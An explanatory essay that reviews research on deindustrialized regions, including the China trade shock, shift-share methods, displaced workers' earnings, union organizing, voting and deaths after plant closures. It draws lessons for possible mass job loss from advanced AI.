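# Lessons from Deindustrialized Regions for Mass Job Loss from Advanced AI

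## What deindustrialization is and how its effects are measured

Deindustrialization is a lasting fall in the number or share of manufacturing and mining jobs in a place. Since the middle of the twentieth century, it has changed most of the old industrial regions of Europe and North America, including the British coalfields, the Ruhr valley in Germany, and the furniture and textile towns of the American South. Researchers have tracked what happened afterward to the people who lived there, and their findings are some of the closest available evidence on what would happen in a country where advanced AI did much of the paid work. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most paid cognitive work at least as well and as cheaply as people.

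Deindustrialization is far from an exact match for mass job loss from advanced AI. When a mine or mill closed in a rich democracy, employers elsewhere in the country still needed most of their workers. Those workers' taxes paid for the benefits that went to the affected town, and laid-off miners and millhands could, at least in principle, move somewhere that was hiring.

### Terms and outcomes

Manufacturing's share of American jobs fell from 13.2 percent at the start of 2000 to 8.4 percent at the end of 2019, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay from the Washington research group Equitable Growth. A share can fall only because other sectors grow, as when a city adds hospitals and keeps its factories, and that probably does little harm. In most of the painful cases, the number of manufacturing jobs fell too.

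Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work, not because of the worker's conduct. Deindustrialization can happen with surprisingly little displacement. Equitable Growth reports that in the American areas that faced more competition from Chinese imports, 56 percent of the decline in factory employment between 2000 and 2019 came from young people not entering factory jobs. Counts of displaced workers don't include these young people because they were never dismissed.

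Displacement is also common well outside manufacturing. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts workers as displaced if they lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans who had held their jobs for at least three years were displaced. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. According to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*, manufacturing accounted for 19 percent of the total, more than twice its share of jobs but still a minority.

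Mass displacement is the displacement of a large share of a whole country's workforce within a few years, unlike a mass layoff, which happens at a single firm. Those 3.3 million people are a useful yardstick for it. They were roughly 2 percent of American workers, displaced over three years, and most of them found work again.

Three outcomes matter most for judging how the loss of work affects a society. The first is deaths, both the total and those from drug overdose, suicide and alcohol-related disease, known together as deaths of despair. The second is political participation, mainly turnout (the share of eligible citizens who vote), though many studies look at whom people vote for instead. The third is bargaining power, workers' ability to win better pay or conditions from employers. Researchers can seldom observe this directly, so they infer it from wages or union membership.

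Leverage, as distinct from bargaining power with an employer, is people's ability to make governments and firms listen to them because those institutions need something from them. A miner whose pit has closed has no bargaining power left with the mining company, but he may still have leverage over the government, which wants his vote and depends on taxes from his neighbors' wages. A study of one depressed region cannot test whether such leverage would survive if labor in general lost its value, because labor kept its value outside the region.

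### Comparing places by their old industries

A before-and-after comparison of a single town proves little, because overdoses, wages and voting also change for national reasons, and a town may lose jobs because its firms were badly run. Economists therefore compare many places and rank them by exposure, meaning how hard a shock should hit each place given the industries it had beforehand. In American studies the place is usually a commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labor market. The US mainland has 722 of them.

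The best-known version comes from Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, who applied it to the rise in imports from China. Put into words, the recipe is to take each industry's share of local jobs, multiply it by the national rise in imports per worker in that industry, and add up the results:

Eᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ)

Here Eᵢ is the exposure of area i, Lᵢⱼ is the number of jobs in industry j in that area, Lᵢ is the total number of jobs in the area, ΔMⱼ is the national rise in imports of industry j's products, and Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce. Such a measure is called "shift-share" because it weights national shifts by local shares.

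In an invented example, furniture makers employ 20 percent of workers in the town of Oakfield and 2 percent in Riverton. Furniture imports then rise by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country, while other imports stay flat. Oakfield's exposure is 0.20 × $10,000, or $2,000 per worker, and Riverton's is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. If Riverton also had 10 percent of its workers in shoemaking, and shoe imports rose by $15,000 per shoe worker, its exposure would rise by $1,500 to $1,700, close to Oakfield's. The mix of industries within manufacturing matters a great deal in practice, since the overall size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure that Autor and colleagues measured.

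Exposure is only a prediction, so the next step is to check whether more exposed places in fact fared worse. The preferred estimate in "The China Syndrome" is that an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults with factory jobs by 0.596 percentage points. With furniture as the only shock, Oakfield's exposure exceeds Riverton's by $1,800, so its share should fall by about 1.07 points more. If each town has 50,000 working-age adults, Oakfield would lose around 540 more factory jobs than Riverton.

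The score is rough because the imported tables don't go to Oakfield in particular, and the formula spreads their effect evenly over all furniture workers, whether they make expensive hand-finished pieces or the cheap ones that imports replace. The same formula works for other shocks, such as the number of robots installed per worker in each industry. The outcome can also be a death rate or a vote share.

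The comparison shows cause and effect only if exposure is unrelated to whatever else was going on in these towns. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, describe two ways this can hold. The first is that the national shocks hit industries more or less at random, and there are enough industries for the peculiarities of furniture towns and shoe towns to average out. The second is that the local industry shares are unrelated to how towns would have changed without the import surge, so that towns with a lot of furniture making would have followed the same path as towns with little. A researcher needs one of these conditions and has to argue for it from knowledge of the case.

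Autor and colleagues worried, for example, that imports also rise when American demand booms, which would make imports look less harmful than they are. They used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that came from China's side. Using those exports, together with older employment figures, raised the estimate from 0.171 points to 0.596. They also found little sign that the exposed areas had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

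Political studies have been less careful on average. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park, 2026) found that only about half of the articles in that field since 2021 cited either condition, and that many of those neither argued for it nor tested it. Park also reran a well-known study of Chinese imports and voting in Europe with what he considered the correct procedure, and the result was no longer statistically significant. One general difficulty is that towns with the same industries tend to experience similar economic shocks even when they are far apart, so treating them as independent cases can overstate the certainty of a result. Park died before finishing the manuscript, and one replication does not overturn a literature, but his work is a reason to be less confident in findings about votes than in findings about jobs.

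#### What the comparison leaves out

The 1.07-point gap between Oakfield and Riverton is consistent with many different changes in national factory employment. Riverton may have lost nothing and Oakfield 1.07 points, or Riverton may have lost 2 points and Oakfield 3.07. Riverton may even have gained, because its factories picked up orders that Oakfield's could no longer fill. To get from local gaps to a national total, Autor and colleagues had to assume that imports reduced total factory employment rather than only shifting it between areas. They thought this plausible given the size of the American trade deficit, but they could not confirm it by comparing areas.

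Later attempts to fill the gap disagree about whether earlier estimates of the losses were too low or too high. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2019), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, let each zone's results depend on other zones' exposure as well as its own. They found that employment and wages grew more slowly where nearby zones were hit harder, and that total losses were well above earlier estimates. Ugolini and Verma (2025), in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks*, found that the loss of local suppliers made things worse, but that producers in less affected places took over some of the lost business. On balance, their model reduced the estimated fall in manufacturing employment by about 60 percent. Both results depend on assumptions about how regions trade with each other, and it is hard to say which is more reliable.

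For a local shock, this dispute is about the size of the effect, but it would be more serious for advanced AI. If AI displaced office workers in every town at once, most of the effect would be common to all towns, and a comparison between towns would miss it because it measures only how they differ.

Migration causes a different problem because it changes who is counted, so an area's employment can recover even when many of its earlier workers do not. In the areas that Chinese imports hit, growth in other sectors had made up for the lost factory jobs by 2013, at least in number, but the new jobs went largely to other people. Equitable Growth describes these newcomers as disproportionately young, female, college-educated, and Hispanic or foreign-born. The original factory workers mostly stayed where they were, with weaker earnings growth, and some stopped working altogether.

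Out-migration can distort death rates and turnout in the same way. If healthy young adults leave a town, its death rate can rise without anyone's health getting worse. Adjusting for age removes part of this effect. If habitual voters leave, turnout falls even though no one has stopped voting.

### Following people through a mass layoff

The other main design follows individuals. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) established the standard version, using quarterly earnings records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers from 1974 to 1986. It compared displaced workers' earnings with an estimate of what they would have earned had they kept their jobs, based on the earnings of similar workers who stayed employed.

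People leave jobs for many reasons, and employers may choose to dismiss workers who were doing badly anyway. The study therefore concentrated on workers who left firms in steep decline, where employment in the year after the departure was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. Workers who lost jobs during cuts that large probably did not lose them because of poor performance. Everyone in the sample had been with the same employer since at least 1974, so those who lost jobs in the 1980s had six or more years of service.

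The calculation has this form:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Worker i's earnings in quarter t (y) depend on a constant for that worker (α), which captures lasting differences such as skill; the state of the economy in that quarter (γ); age and sex (x); whether the worker has been displaced, and when (D); and everything else (ε). The indicator D equals one when the worker is k quarters past displacement, with negative k for the quarters before it. The coefficients δₖ trace the earnings loss quarter by quarter, from five years before displacement to more than six years after.

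Workers' earnings started to fall about three years before they lost their jobs, and by their last quarter of work they were already earning around $1,000 less than Jacobson and colleagues predicted. Six years after displacement, they were still $1,500 a quarter short, a loss equal to about 25 percent of their former earnings, with little sign of further recovery. Because earnings fell before the job ended, the study would have found a loss nearly 50 percent smaller if it had used only the final year on the job as its baseline.

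The losses also depended on the local labor market. Workers displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in 1982 and 1983, lost about $700 more per quarter in the long run than those around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 percent. Even so, if the labor market across the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller. We can't learn much from either city about job loss in a country where few employers anywhere are hiring.

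The 25 percent figure may not hold over time. Helm, Kuegler and Schoenberg found in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* that wage losses after displacement have grown, especially for low-paid workers, partly because more of them have to move into service jobs at lower-paying firms.

#### Who falls outside the layoff data

About 20 percent of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their firms never again had earnings in the state. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, and others had not found work. Jacobson and colleagues kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year. This avoids counting voluntary retirement as harm from job loss, but it also excludes people who never worked again, who may well have suffered most.

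A larger difficulty arises when a whole industry disappears, because no similar workers remain in their jobs to serve as a comparison. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) matched each of 2,152 British miners who lost their jobs between 1979 and 1995 to a manual factory worker of similar age, pay, hours and location. This was a sensible choice, but British manufacturing was also shedding jobs in those years, so the comparison workers' own prospects were worsening to some degree. Finding an unaffected group would be even harder with mass displacement by AI.

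Layoff studies also miss harm to people who were not laid off. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with coworkers who had kept their jobs at the same firm, the estimated loss after five years fell from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200. The gap was smaller because the coworkers had fallen behind too. Such data leave out shopkeepers, retired people and children entirely.

Area comparisons include people who did not lose a job. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) compared areas by their exposure to the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. It found that death rates rose in more exposed areas across all broad age and sex groups, including groups in which few people could have lost a factory job. The rise was steepest among working-age men, whose employment had also fallen most, but area averages do not show how many of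 the men who died had lost their jobs.

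## Chinese imports and American factory towns: jobs, unions and votes

The surge in American imports from China, usually called the China shock, is one of the few shocks through which economists have followed both regions and their workers. They found that regions recovered in ways that most of their original workers did not. Other researchers have used it to study union organizing and elections. Together, this research makes the China shock a good case for examining what happens to people's bargaining power and political voice when local employers no longer need them.

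Chinese goods made up 0.6 percent of American spending in 1991 and 4.6 percent in 2007. Much of the growth came from reforms inside China, where factories gained access to foreign technology and more than 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities. Congress made China's low tariff rates permanent in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the following year. By 2007, according to the 2013 study by Autor and colleagues, China supplied more than 40 percent of American imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic shoes.

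Few economists expected lasting local harm from Chinese imports. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recall in *Places versus people* that trade models of the time assumed workers would move between industries and regions, spreading the losses thinly across the country.

### Jobs, earnings and benefit claims

In the 2013 study, Autor and colleagues compared a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. Their estimates imply that between 2000 and 2007 the more exposed zone lost an extra 4.5 percent of its factory workers. Its employment rate fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and average weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8 percent. They found no significant change in population, so people were not leaving in large numbers to look for work elsewhere.

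More people in the heavily exposed zone drew public benefits, and payments per resident for unemployment, disability and income assistance grew by an extra 2 to 3.5 percent. Little of this came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Disability insurance payments rose by more than thirty times as many dollars. Disability insurance is meant for people too ill to work, but it had also become a form of long-term insurance against losing a factory job. Most people who go onto it stay on it until they retire or die, so the new recipients had probably left work for good.

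The national total is less certain. Exposure to Chinese imports rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007. If each $1,000 lowered the share of working-age adults with factory jobs by 0.596 percentage points, the total fall was 1.10 points, or about 2 million jobs. Autor and colleagues cut this estimate roughly in half, to 982,000 jobs, because they could attribute only 48 percent of the variation in import growth to changes on China's side. They estimated that another 548,000 jobs were lost in the 1990s. Equitable Growth later put the loss for 2000 to 2007 at 1.5 million to 2 million, which is between the reduced estimate and the original one.

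Even 2 million jobs in seven years is a modest number for the United States. The China shock was so harmful because it was concentrated in places that made the same goods as Chinese factories. According to research that Autor and colleagues review, tax revenue fell and public services shrank in those places. More children grew up in poverty or with a single parent, and more adults died of overdoses.

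The damage from Chinese imports varied by country. The United States and Britain lost many factory jobs because they bought far more from China without selling it much more. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer because their exports to China grew strongly. In Japan, areas that specialized in the affected industries gained jobs, partly because their factories could use cheaper Chinese components. The harm to workers depended heavily on whether new demand for their work arrived as the old demand disappeared.

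### How places recovered without their workers

The earliest studies stopped around 2007, too soon to show whether the affected areas would recover. For *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues linked employers' earnings records to census data and followed individuals from 2000 to 2019. They grouped people by where they lived at the start, their industry and their earnings, so they could track the number of jobs in a place separately from the careers of the people who had held those jobs.

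Factory employment never recovered. Equitable Growth reports that for each standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports, a measure of how much areas typically differ, an area lost factory jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its working-age population in 2000, or about one manufacturing job in seven. More than a third of American factory workers lived in areas with a shock at least that large.

Job growth in other sectors more than made up for these losses, mostly in grocery stores, doctors' offices, schools and restaurants. Many of the newcomers who filled these jobs had been children when the shock began, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. Women gained far more than men, although both had lost about the same number of factory jobs. For each standard deviation of exposure, women's employment outside manufacturing grew by 1.54 percentage points and men's by 0.57.

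The new jobs were worse on the whole. In 2000, 43 percent of factory workers without a college degree were in the top third of American earners, compared with 23 percent of similar workers in other sectors. Almost all the lost factory jobs paid middle or high wages, while about two-thirds of the area's overall job growth up to 2019 was in the lowest-paid third. The employment rate also stayed low because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, so an area could have more jobs than before the shock but a smaller share of adults in work.

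Immigrants moved to these places despite their poor record. Equitable Growth suspects that they came for low rents, empty commercial buildings and a growing number of retired people who needed care and services. Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older Americans, paid for much of what those retirees bought. If this explanation is right, the recovery relied partly on money from outside the region, much of it from taxes on wages. Those taxes would bring in less after mass job loss from AI.

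#### Which workers lost most

The lowest-paid factory workers lost the most employment. Those in the bottom third of American earners in 2000 became much less likely to have any job. Workers in the middle third also lost jobs, and many who kept working fell into the bottom third. Workers in the top third at first fell slightly behind similar workers in less exposed areas, but they had caught up by 2019. Losses were also greater for people without a college degree.

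Few of the original workers moved into the new service jobs, and most stayed in manufacturing until they retired. They also became less likely to leave the area than factory workers in places with less import competition, and white men accounted for all of that difference. Equitable Growth offers several possible reasons, including family ties, attachment to the place, the cost of moving and the appeal of public benefits in a town that had become cheaper to live in. Another is that the same imports were hurting the places where a furniture worker might have found similar work. The data cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

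Companies adapted more easily than their workers did. Imports shifted employment from manufacturing to other work, and about 40 percent of that shift took place inside firms that cut production in one location and hired in another. The cuts fell largely on low-wage parts of the South, while much of the hiring was for design, management and marketing in cities with many graduates. A company could therefore be growing and still have no work for a machine operator it had laid off.

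### Union elections and union membership

Workers in private American companies usually form a union by winning an election. At least 30 percent of the workers have to express support before the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, will hold a secret ballot, and the union then needs a majority. The number of these elections fell from just over 6,800 in 1964 to just over 1,600 in 2008. Most of that drop had nothing to do with China, but the decline sped up around 2000. *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing* (Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar, 2026) attributes nearly all of this acceleration to Chinese imports.

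Charles and colleagues base their measure of exposure on the tariff decision of 2000. Until then, Congress had to renew China's low tariffs every year, and a failure to renew would have raised them sharply in some industries and only slightly in others. For example, if the tariff on shoes were 10 percent with renewal and 45 percent without it, an American company thinking of buying shoes from China would have risked a 35-point increase. When Congress made the low rates permanent, that risk went away, and imports grew fastest in the industries where it had been largest. Charles and colleagues combined these tariff gaps with each commuting zone's mix of jobs in 1990 to build a shift-share measure. They got essentially the same results with the import-based measure from "The China Syndrome".

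In the 2023 working-paper version, Charles and colleagues find that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports reduced the number of union elections between 2001 and 2007 by 11 to 21 percent in an industry and by 15 to 25 percent in a commuting zone. The commuting-zone result also held for workers in sectors that did not compete with imports. Elections that the union won fell by about as much as elections overall, so unions did not just stop holding votes they were likely to lose.

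Charles and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model in which a worker weighs the likely gain from a union against the risk of losing her job. Employers often retaliate against organizers, and a union that wins higher wages may also lead a firm to employ fewer people. Suppose a warehouse worker thinks a union would be worth $2,000 to her and has an even chance of winning, so her expected gain is $1,000. She also thinks organizing adds 5 percentage points to the chance that her boss will fire her. If losing her job would cost her $10,000, the expected cost is $500, and organizing is worth the risk. Then the furniture plant across town closes, and hundreds of people start looking for work. Losing her job would now cost her $30,000, which raises the expected cost to $1,500, so she decides against organizing even though nothing has changed at the warehouse.

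Imports can also shrink the gain itself, because a company losing customers to China has less profit to share. Charles and colleagues tested this using wages in private-sector union contracts since 1990. In a manufacturing industry at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports, the average negotiated raise was 18 percent smaller than it would have been at the 25th.

The paper's best evidence that fear of dismissal kept workers from organizing comes from differences between states. Some states explicitly protect workers against retaliation for actions such as organizing, and local exposure to Chinese imports reduced union elections much less in those states. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because those states may differ from the others in further ways that favor unions.

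Fear of job loss seems to have done more to keep workers out of new unions than the weakness of the companies that faced imports. According to the working paper, import exposure in their own industry kept 32,000 to 57,000 manufacturing workers from joining newly formed unions between 2001 and 2007. Exposure in the local labor market kept out 272,000 to 483,000 workers across all sectors. This is one of the more worrying results from the China shock for advanced AI, because workers whose jobs AI could not do might still lose bargaining power if many of their neighbors were looking for work.

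*The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization* (Ahlquist and Downey, 2023), which covers 1990 to 2014, seems to point the other way. It found only a modest decline in union membership within manufacturing. Unionized factories tended to make higher-quality goods, which competed less directly with Chinese products. The low-quality imports did more harm to factories in right-to-work states, where unions cannot require the workers they represent to pay fees. Outside manufacturing, import competition raised union membership, because less educated women moved from retail into health care and education, where unions are stronger. The paper estimates that Chinese imports prevented 26 percent of the decline in the national membership rate that would otherwise have occurred.

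Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Elections create new unions, but the membership rate also rises when people take jobs in workplaces that already have one. If 100 women move from shops where 5 percent of the staff are union members to schools and hospitals where 30 percent are, and they join at the same rate as their new colleagues, membership rises by 25 without an election. Much of this growth could not have appeared in the election data because the National Labor Relations Board does not cover public schools.

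Some disagreement remains. Ahlquist and Downey compared 50 states and 64 industries, while Charles and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones and 357 industries, a finer breakdown that should detect local effects better. The move away from retail also conflicts somewhat with the finding that retail was among the fastest-growing sectors in trade-hit areas. This may be because that work covers a later period, ending in 2019, or because newcomers took so many of the jobs.

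The rise in membership is thus weaker evidence of bargaining power than it looks. The women who moved into schools and hospitals benefited from unions that earlier workers had built, and they could do so only because those sectors were hiring. Meanwhile, workers in areas with heavy import competition started fewer unions.

### Votes in trade-hit areas

Displaced workers may still have leverage over politicians, who need their votes. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied how the China shock affected American politics between 2000 and 2016. Congressional districts often span several commuting zones, so the team divided the country into pieces that each lay within one county and one district, and assigned each piece its commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports.

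The conservative television channel Fox News gained market share in areas more exposed to Chinese imports. Campaign donations from strongly left-wing and right-wing donors increased, but those from moderates did not. Exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and the gains went to conservative Republicans rather than moderates. Exposed counties also moved toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections.

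The Republican share of the vote in congressional elections barely changed, and in some years it fell. But Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where they could decide the result, while Democrats gained votes in uncompetitive districts and won no extra seats from them. Small shifts in the total vote could therefore have a large effect on who sat in Congress.

The shift also depended on an area's racial makeup. Exposed areas with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with nonwhite majorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. Autor and colleagues caution that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and they describe their overall evidence as "strong though not definitive". Still, a national drift to the right would not easily explain movement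 toward both ends of the spectrum.

They offer several explanations but cannot choose among them. Job losses increase the need for public benefits and reduce local tax revenue, so groups may compete harder for the remaining public money and turn to the party they see as theirs. Hardship may also strengthen people's attachment to a national or ethnic group. In one economic model they discuss, this attachment leads people who lose from trade to want more protection from imports and less redistribution of income. Politicians may then stir up such feelings to get their supporters to vote. If the model is right, people who lose their jobs to AI would not necessarily demand the income support that economists might expect.

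Politicians did respond to these voters, at least on trade. Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect was the same in safe Republican and safe Democratic seats and about twice as large in competitive ones. This is fairly direct evidence that these voters had leverage, since the members who most needed their votes responded the most.

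#### Western Europe

Studies of Europe mostly find a shift to the right as well. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that support for nationalist and isolationist parties grew more in western European regions with more exposure to Chinese imports. In separate work, they found that more exposed British regions voted more strongly to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. Other studies cited by Autor and colleagues found gains for the far right in French and German regions that faced more competition from low-wage countries.

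One reason for caution about the European evidence is that a well-known result lost its statistical significance in Park's reanalysis. Europe also has many more parties than the United States, and those that oppose trade tend to oppose immigration and the European Union too, so it is hard to tell which of these positions attracted voters.

### Tariffs that won votes without bringing back jobs

In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 percent to 21.0 percent. Its stated aim was to bring jobs back to America. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0 percent to 21.8 percent, and the federal government paid American farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports. This gave economists an unusual chance to test whether voters reward help that does not work.

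In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2025) compared commuting zones by how much of their industry the new tariffs protected, how much foreign retaliation they faced and how much farm aid they received. They followed employment to the end of 2023 and presidential voting to 2024. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, for average levels of tariffs and aid. The vote share is Donald Trump's share of votes for the two main parties.

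| Policy | Employment rate, to 2023 | Trump's vote share, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American import tariffs | +0.13 | +0.88 |
| Foreign retaliatory tariffs | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| American farm subsidies | +0.06 | +0.11 |

The import tariffs' effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no sign of new manufacturing jobs or a noticeable rise in earnings. Their effect on votes was larger and statistically significant. In surveys, more people in protected areas also called themselves Republicans.

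Protected industries sold more, but about half of the increase came from higher prices. They invested more in equipment, while their spending on wages hardly changed. Industries that bought a lot of newly taxed parts and materials may have lost jobs, though the estimates are imprecise. The policy helped certain industries but did little for their workers, and the same could happen with measures to protect industries from AI.

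Autor and colleagues then looked into why voters rewarded the tariffs anyway. They found little sign that people in protected areas knew more about the policy, since residents of more exposed states did not search for it online more than others did. People in protected areas were also no more likely than people elsewhere to say that their household income had risen, which suggests that they did not believe the tariffs had made them better off. In a national poll from August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, though 60 percent thought that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that many voters may have valued the intention to confront China and protect jobs.

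That explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect. A question about household income does not show what people believed about jobs in their town, and some may have hoped for gains that had not yet arrived. Autor and colleagues also report a predicted Republican gain of 1.2 points in areas where the original China shock had been severe and 0.5 points where it had been mild. But they apply the same estimated response to every area, and the hard-hit areas had received nearly twice as much tariff protection, so the difference does not show that lasting resentment made voters there more responsive to a given tariff.

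The tariffs are mixed evidence on the political leverage of areas hurt by trade. These areas had enough electoral influence to win a major change in national policy, but they did not get the jobs that were its stated purpose. If voters reward politicians for a policy even when it fails to deliver, politicians have less reason to find out what would help.

### Whether job loss makes people withdraw from politics

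The evidence does not support a general rule that people stop taking part in politics after losing their jobs. If they did, they would have less leverage just when they need it. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2025) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. Some found higher turnout where local unemployment was high, some found that individuals became less likely to vote after losing a job, and others found that changes in income made no difference. Robots and imports may also affect turnout differently.

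The largest American study of layoffs and voting found a small change in turnout and a clearer change in who voted. In *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026) collected about 85,000 layoff notices, which American employers with 100 or more workers must give at least 60 days before a mass layoff or plant closing. They matched counties that had a large announcement with similar counties in the same state that had none, and compared their votes in elections between 1996 and 2024. The median announcement affected 206 workers, about 1.1 percent of the county's labor force.

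After a large announcement, Republican votes as a share of adult citizens fell by 0.32 percentage points, and Democratic votes rose by 0.18 points. Turnout fell by a statistically insignificant 0.14 points in the main analysis, and by a significant 0.19 points when Hernandez Martinez and colleagues compared each election only with earlier ones for the same office. In a county of average size, the gap between the parties changed by about 300 votes. The researchers found no clear effect on who won.

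In surveys of individual voters, turnout among people who leaned Republican fell by 4.2 points after an announcement, relative to people who leaned Democratic. There was little sign that people had switched parties. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues suggest that worry about the local economy may make people care more about unemployment benefits and other public support, which Americans associate with the Democrats. Republicans with those worries may prefer to stay home than to vote for the other party. The researchers say this explanation fits the evidence but do not claim to have shown it.

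This finding can be consistent with the rightward shift in areas exposed to Chinese imports because the two kinds of study measure different effects. Research on the China shock compares areas over many years, during which factories stopped hiring and the local population changed. The layoff study holds local unemployment constant and estimates the added effect of a single announcement. Its results were similar for layoffs outside manufacturing, where there is often no foreign competitor to blame and no tariff to vote for. In Sweden, by contrast, Sirus Dehdari found that layoff notices moved support to the right. Job loss from AI would therefore not necessarily favor one side of politics. The effect could well depend on whom voters held responsible and which party seemed to offer protection.

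The announcements also led to more government aid for residents, but only through programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, which pay out automatically when more people qualify. Spending that is more discretionary, mainly on education and training, did not increase. Controlling for the change in votes barely changed these results, so there is little sign that residents won the extra help through their votes.

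#### Displaced workers who enter politics

In Brazil, Barros and Schmeißer found that losing a job made people more politically active. They linked employment records for all formal workers from 2004 to 2018 with lists of party members and local candidates. They compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers at other firms who had kept theirs, and followed both groups for up to 12 years.

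Displaced workers were over 12 percent more likely to join a political party. They were also 6 percent more likely to run for the local council in the first election cycle after the layoff, and up to 28 percent more likely in the next two. These percentages are relative to the comparison group, and running for office is rare, so the number of additional candidates was small. Displaced workers also gave to candidates and worked on campaigns more often. Parties of the left, center and right all gained members, including the parties of sitting mayors, so anger at whoever was in power was not the cause of the increase, or at least not the main one.

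Barros and Schmeißer argue that losing a job makes politics a more attractive use of someone's time. A laid-off worker gives up less income by campaigning, and a council seat pays a salary. In line with this, the increase in candidacies was largest among people who could expect to lose the most income, and in towns where council members could earn more. The people whom layoffs brought into politics were better educated, younger and more often female than other candidates.

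Free time seems to have affected political participation separately from money. Brazilian workers could claim unemployment benefits again only if at least 16 months had passed since their previous layoff. Barros and Schmeißer compared workers just short of this limit with those just past it. Being eligible made people less likely to be in work and more likely to join a party or run for office. Among the better educated, it raised party membership by 6.2 percent and candidacies by 13.0 percent. Income support may therefore help displaced workers stay politically active, at least those with the education to make use of the time.

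The Brazilian results are limited as evidence about political withdrawal. Voting is compulsory for most adults in Brazil, so the results cannot show whether displaced workers would otherwise have stayed home on election day. Brazilian parties also often reward their members with government jobs, and laid-off workers who already belonged to a party were more likely to find work in the public sector. Some of the new members probably joined a party to look for a job.

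## Trade shocks, plant closures and deaths in the United States

Death rates in the United States tend to fall in recessions, and economists have found the same pattern in Canada and several European countries. Yet more people die after plant closures and import surges, even though these also put people out of work. To explain the difference, Finkelstein and colleagues propose that losing factory jobs raises an area's death rate, while losing other jobs lowers it.

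Looking at separate causes of death explains part of the puzzle. Christopher Ruhm reported in 2000 that total deaths fall in American recessions, but he also found that suicides rise with unemployment. Overdose deaths seem to rise with it too. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites a study of 2006 data in which a 1 percent rise in a county's unemployment rate was associated with a 4.6 percent rise in its overdose death rate. Overdoses and suicides make up a small share of all deaths, so they can increase while the total falls. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because total deaths also rise after trade shocks.

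### Deaths after layoffs and plant closures

The most direct evidence comes from following individual workers. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gap narrowed quickly, but twenty years later their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent above normal. If the increase never went away, a man displaced at forty would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

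Lower and less stable earnings are a likely reason for the extra deaths. In an earlier version of the study, Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) found that these earnings changes could explain an important part of them. Aldenhoff (2014), a student thesis that reviews the published version, attributes 50 to 75 percent of the extra deaths to lasting income loss. These figures rest on correlations, though, and a man may earn less because he is ill.

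Plant closures can also harm people who never worked at the plant. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) studied 112 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants from 1999 to 2016. Twenty-nine were in commuting zones where a plant closed, and the other 83 were in zones where every plant stayed open. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than expected, an increase of 85 percent. The estimate is imprecise because plants closed in only ten commuting zones (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6).

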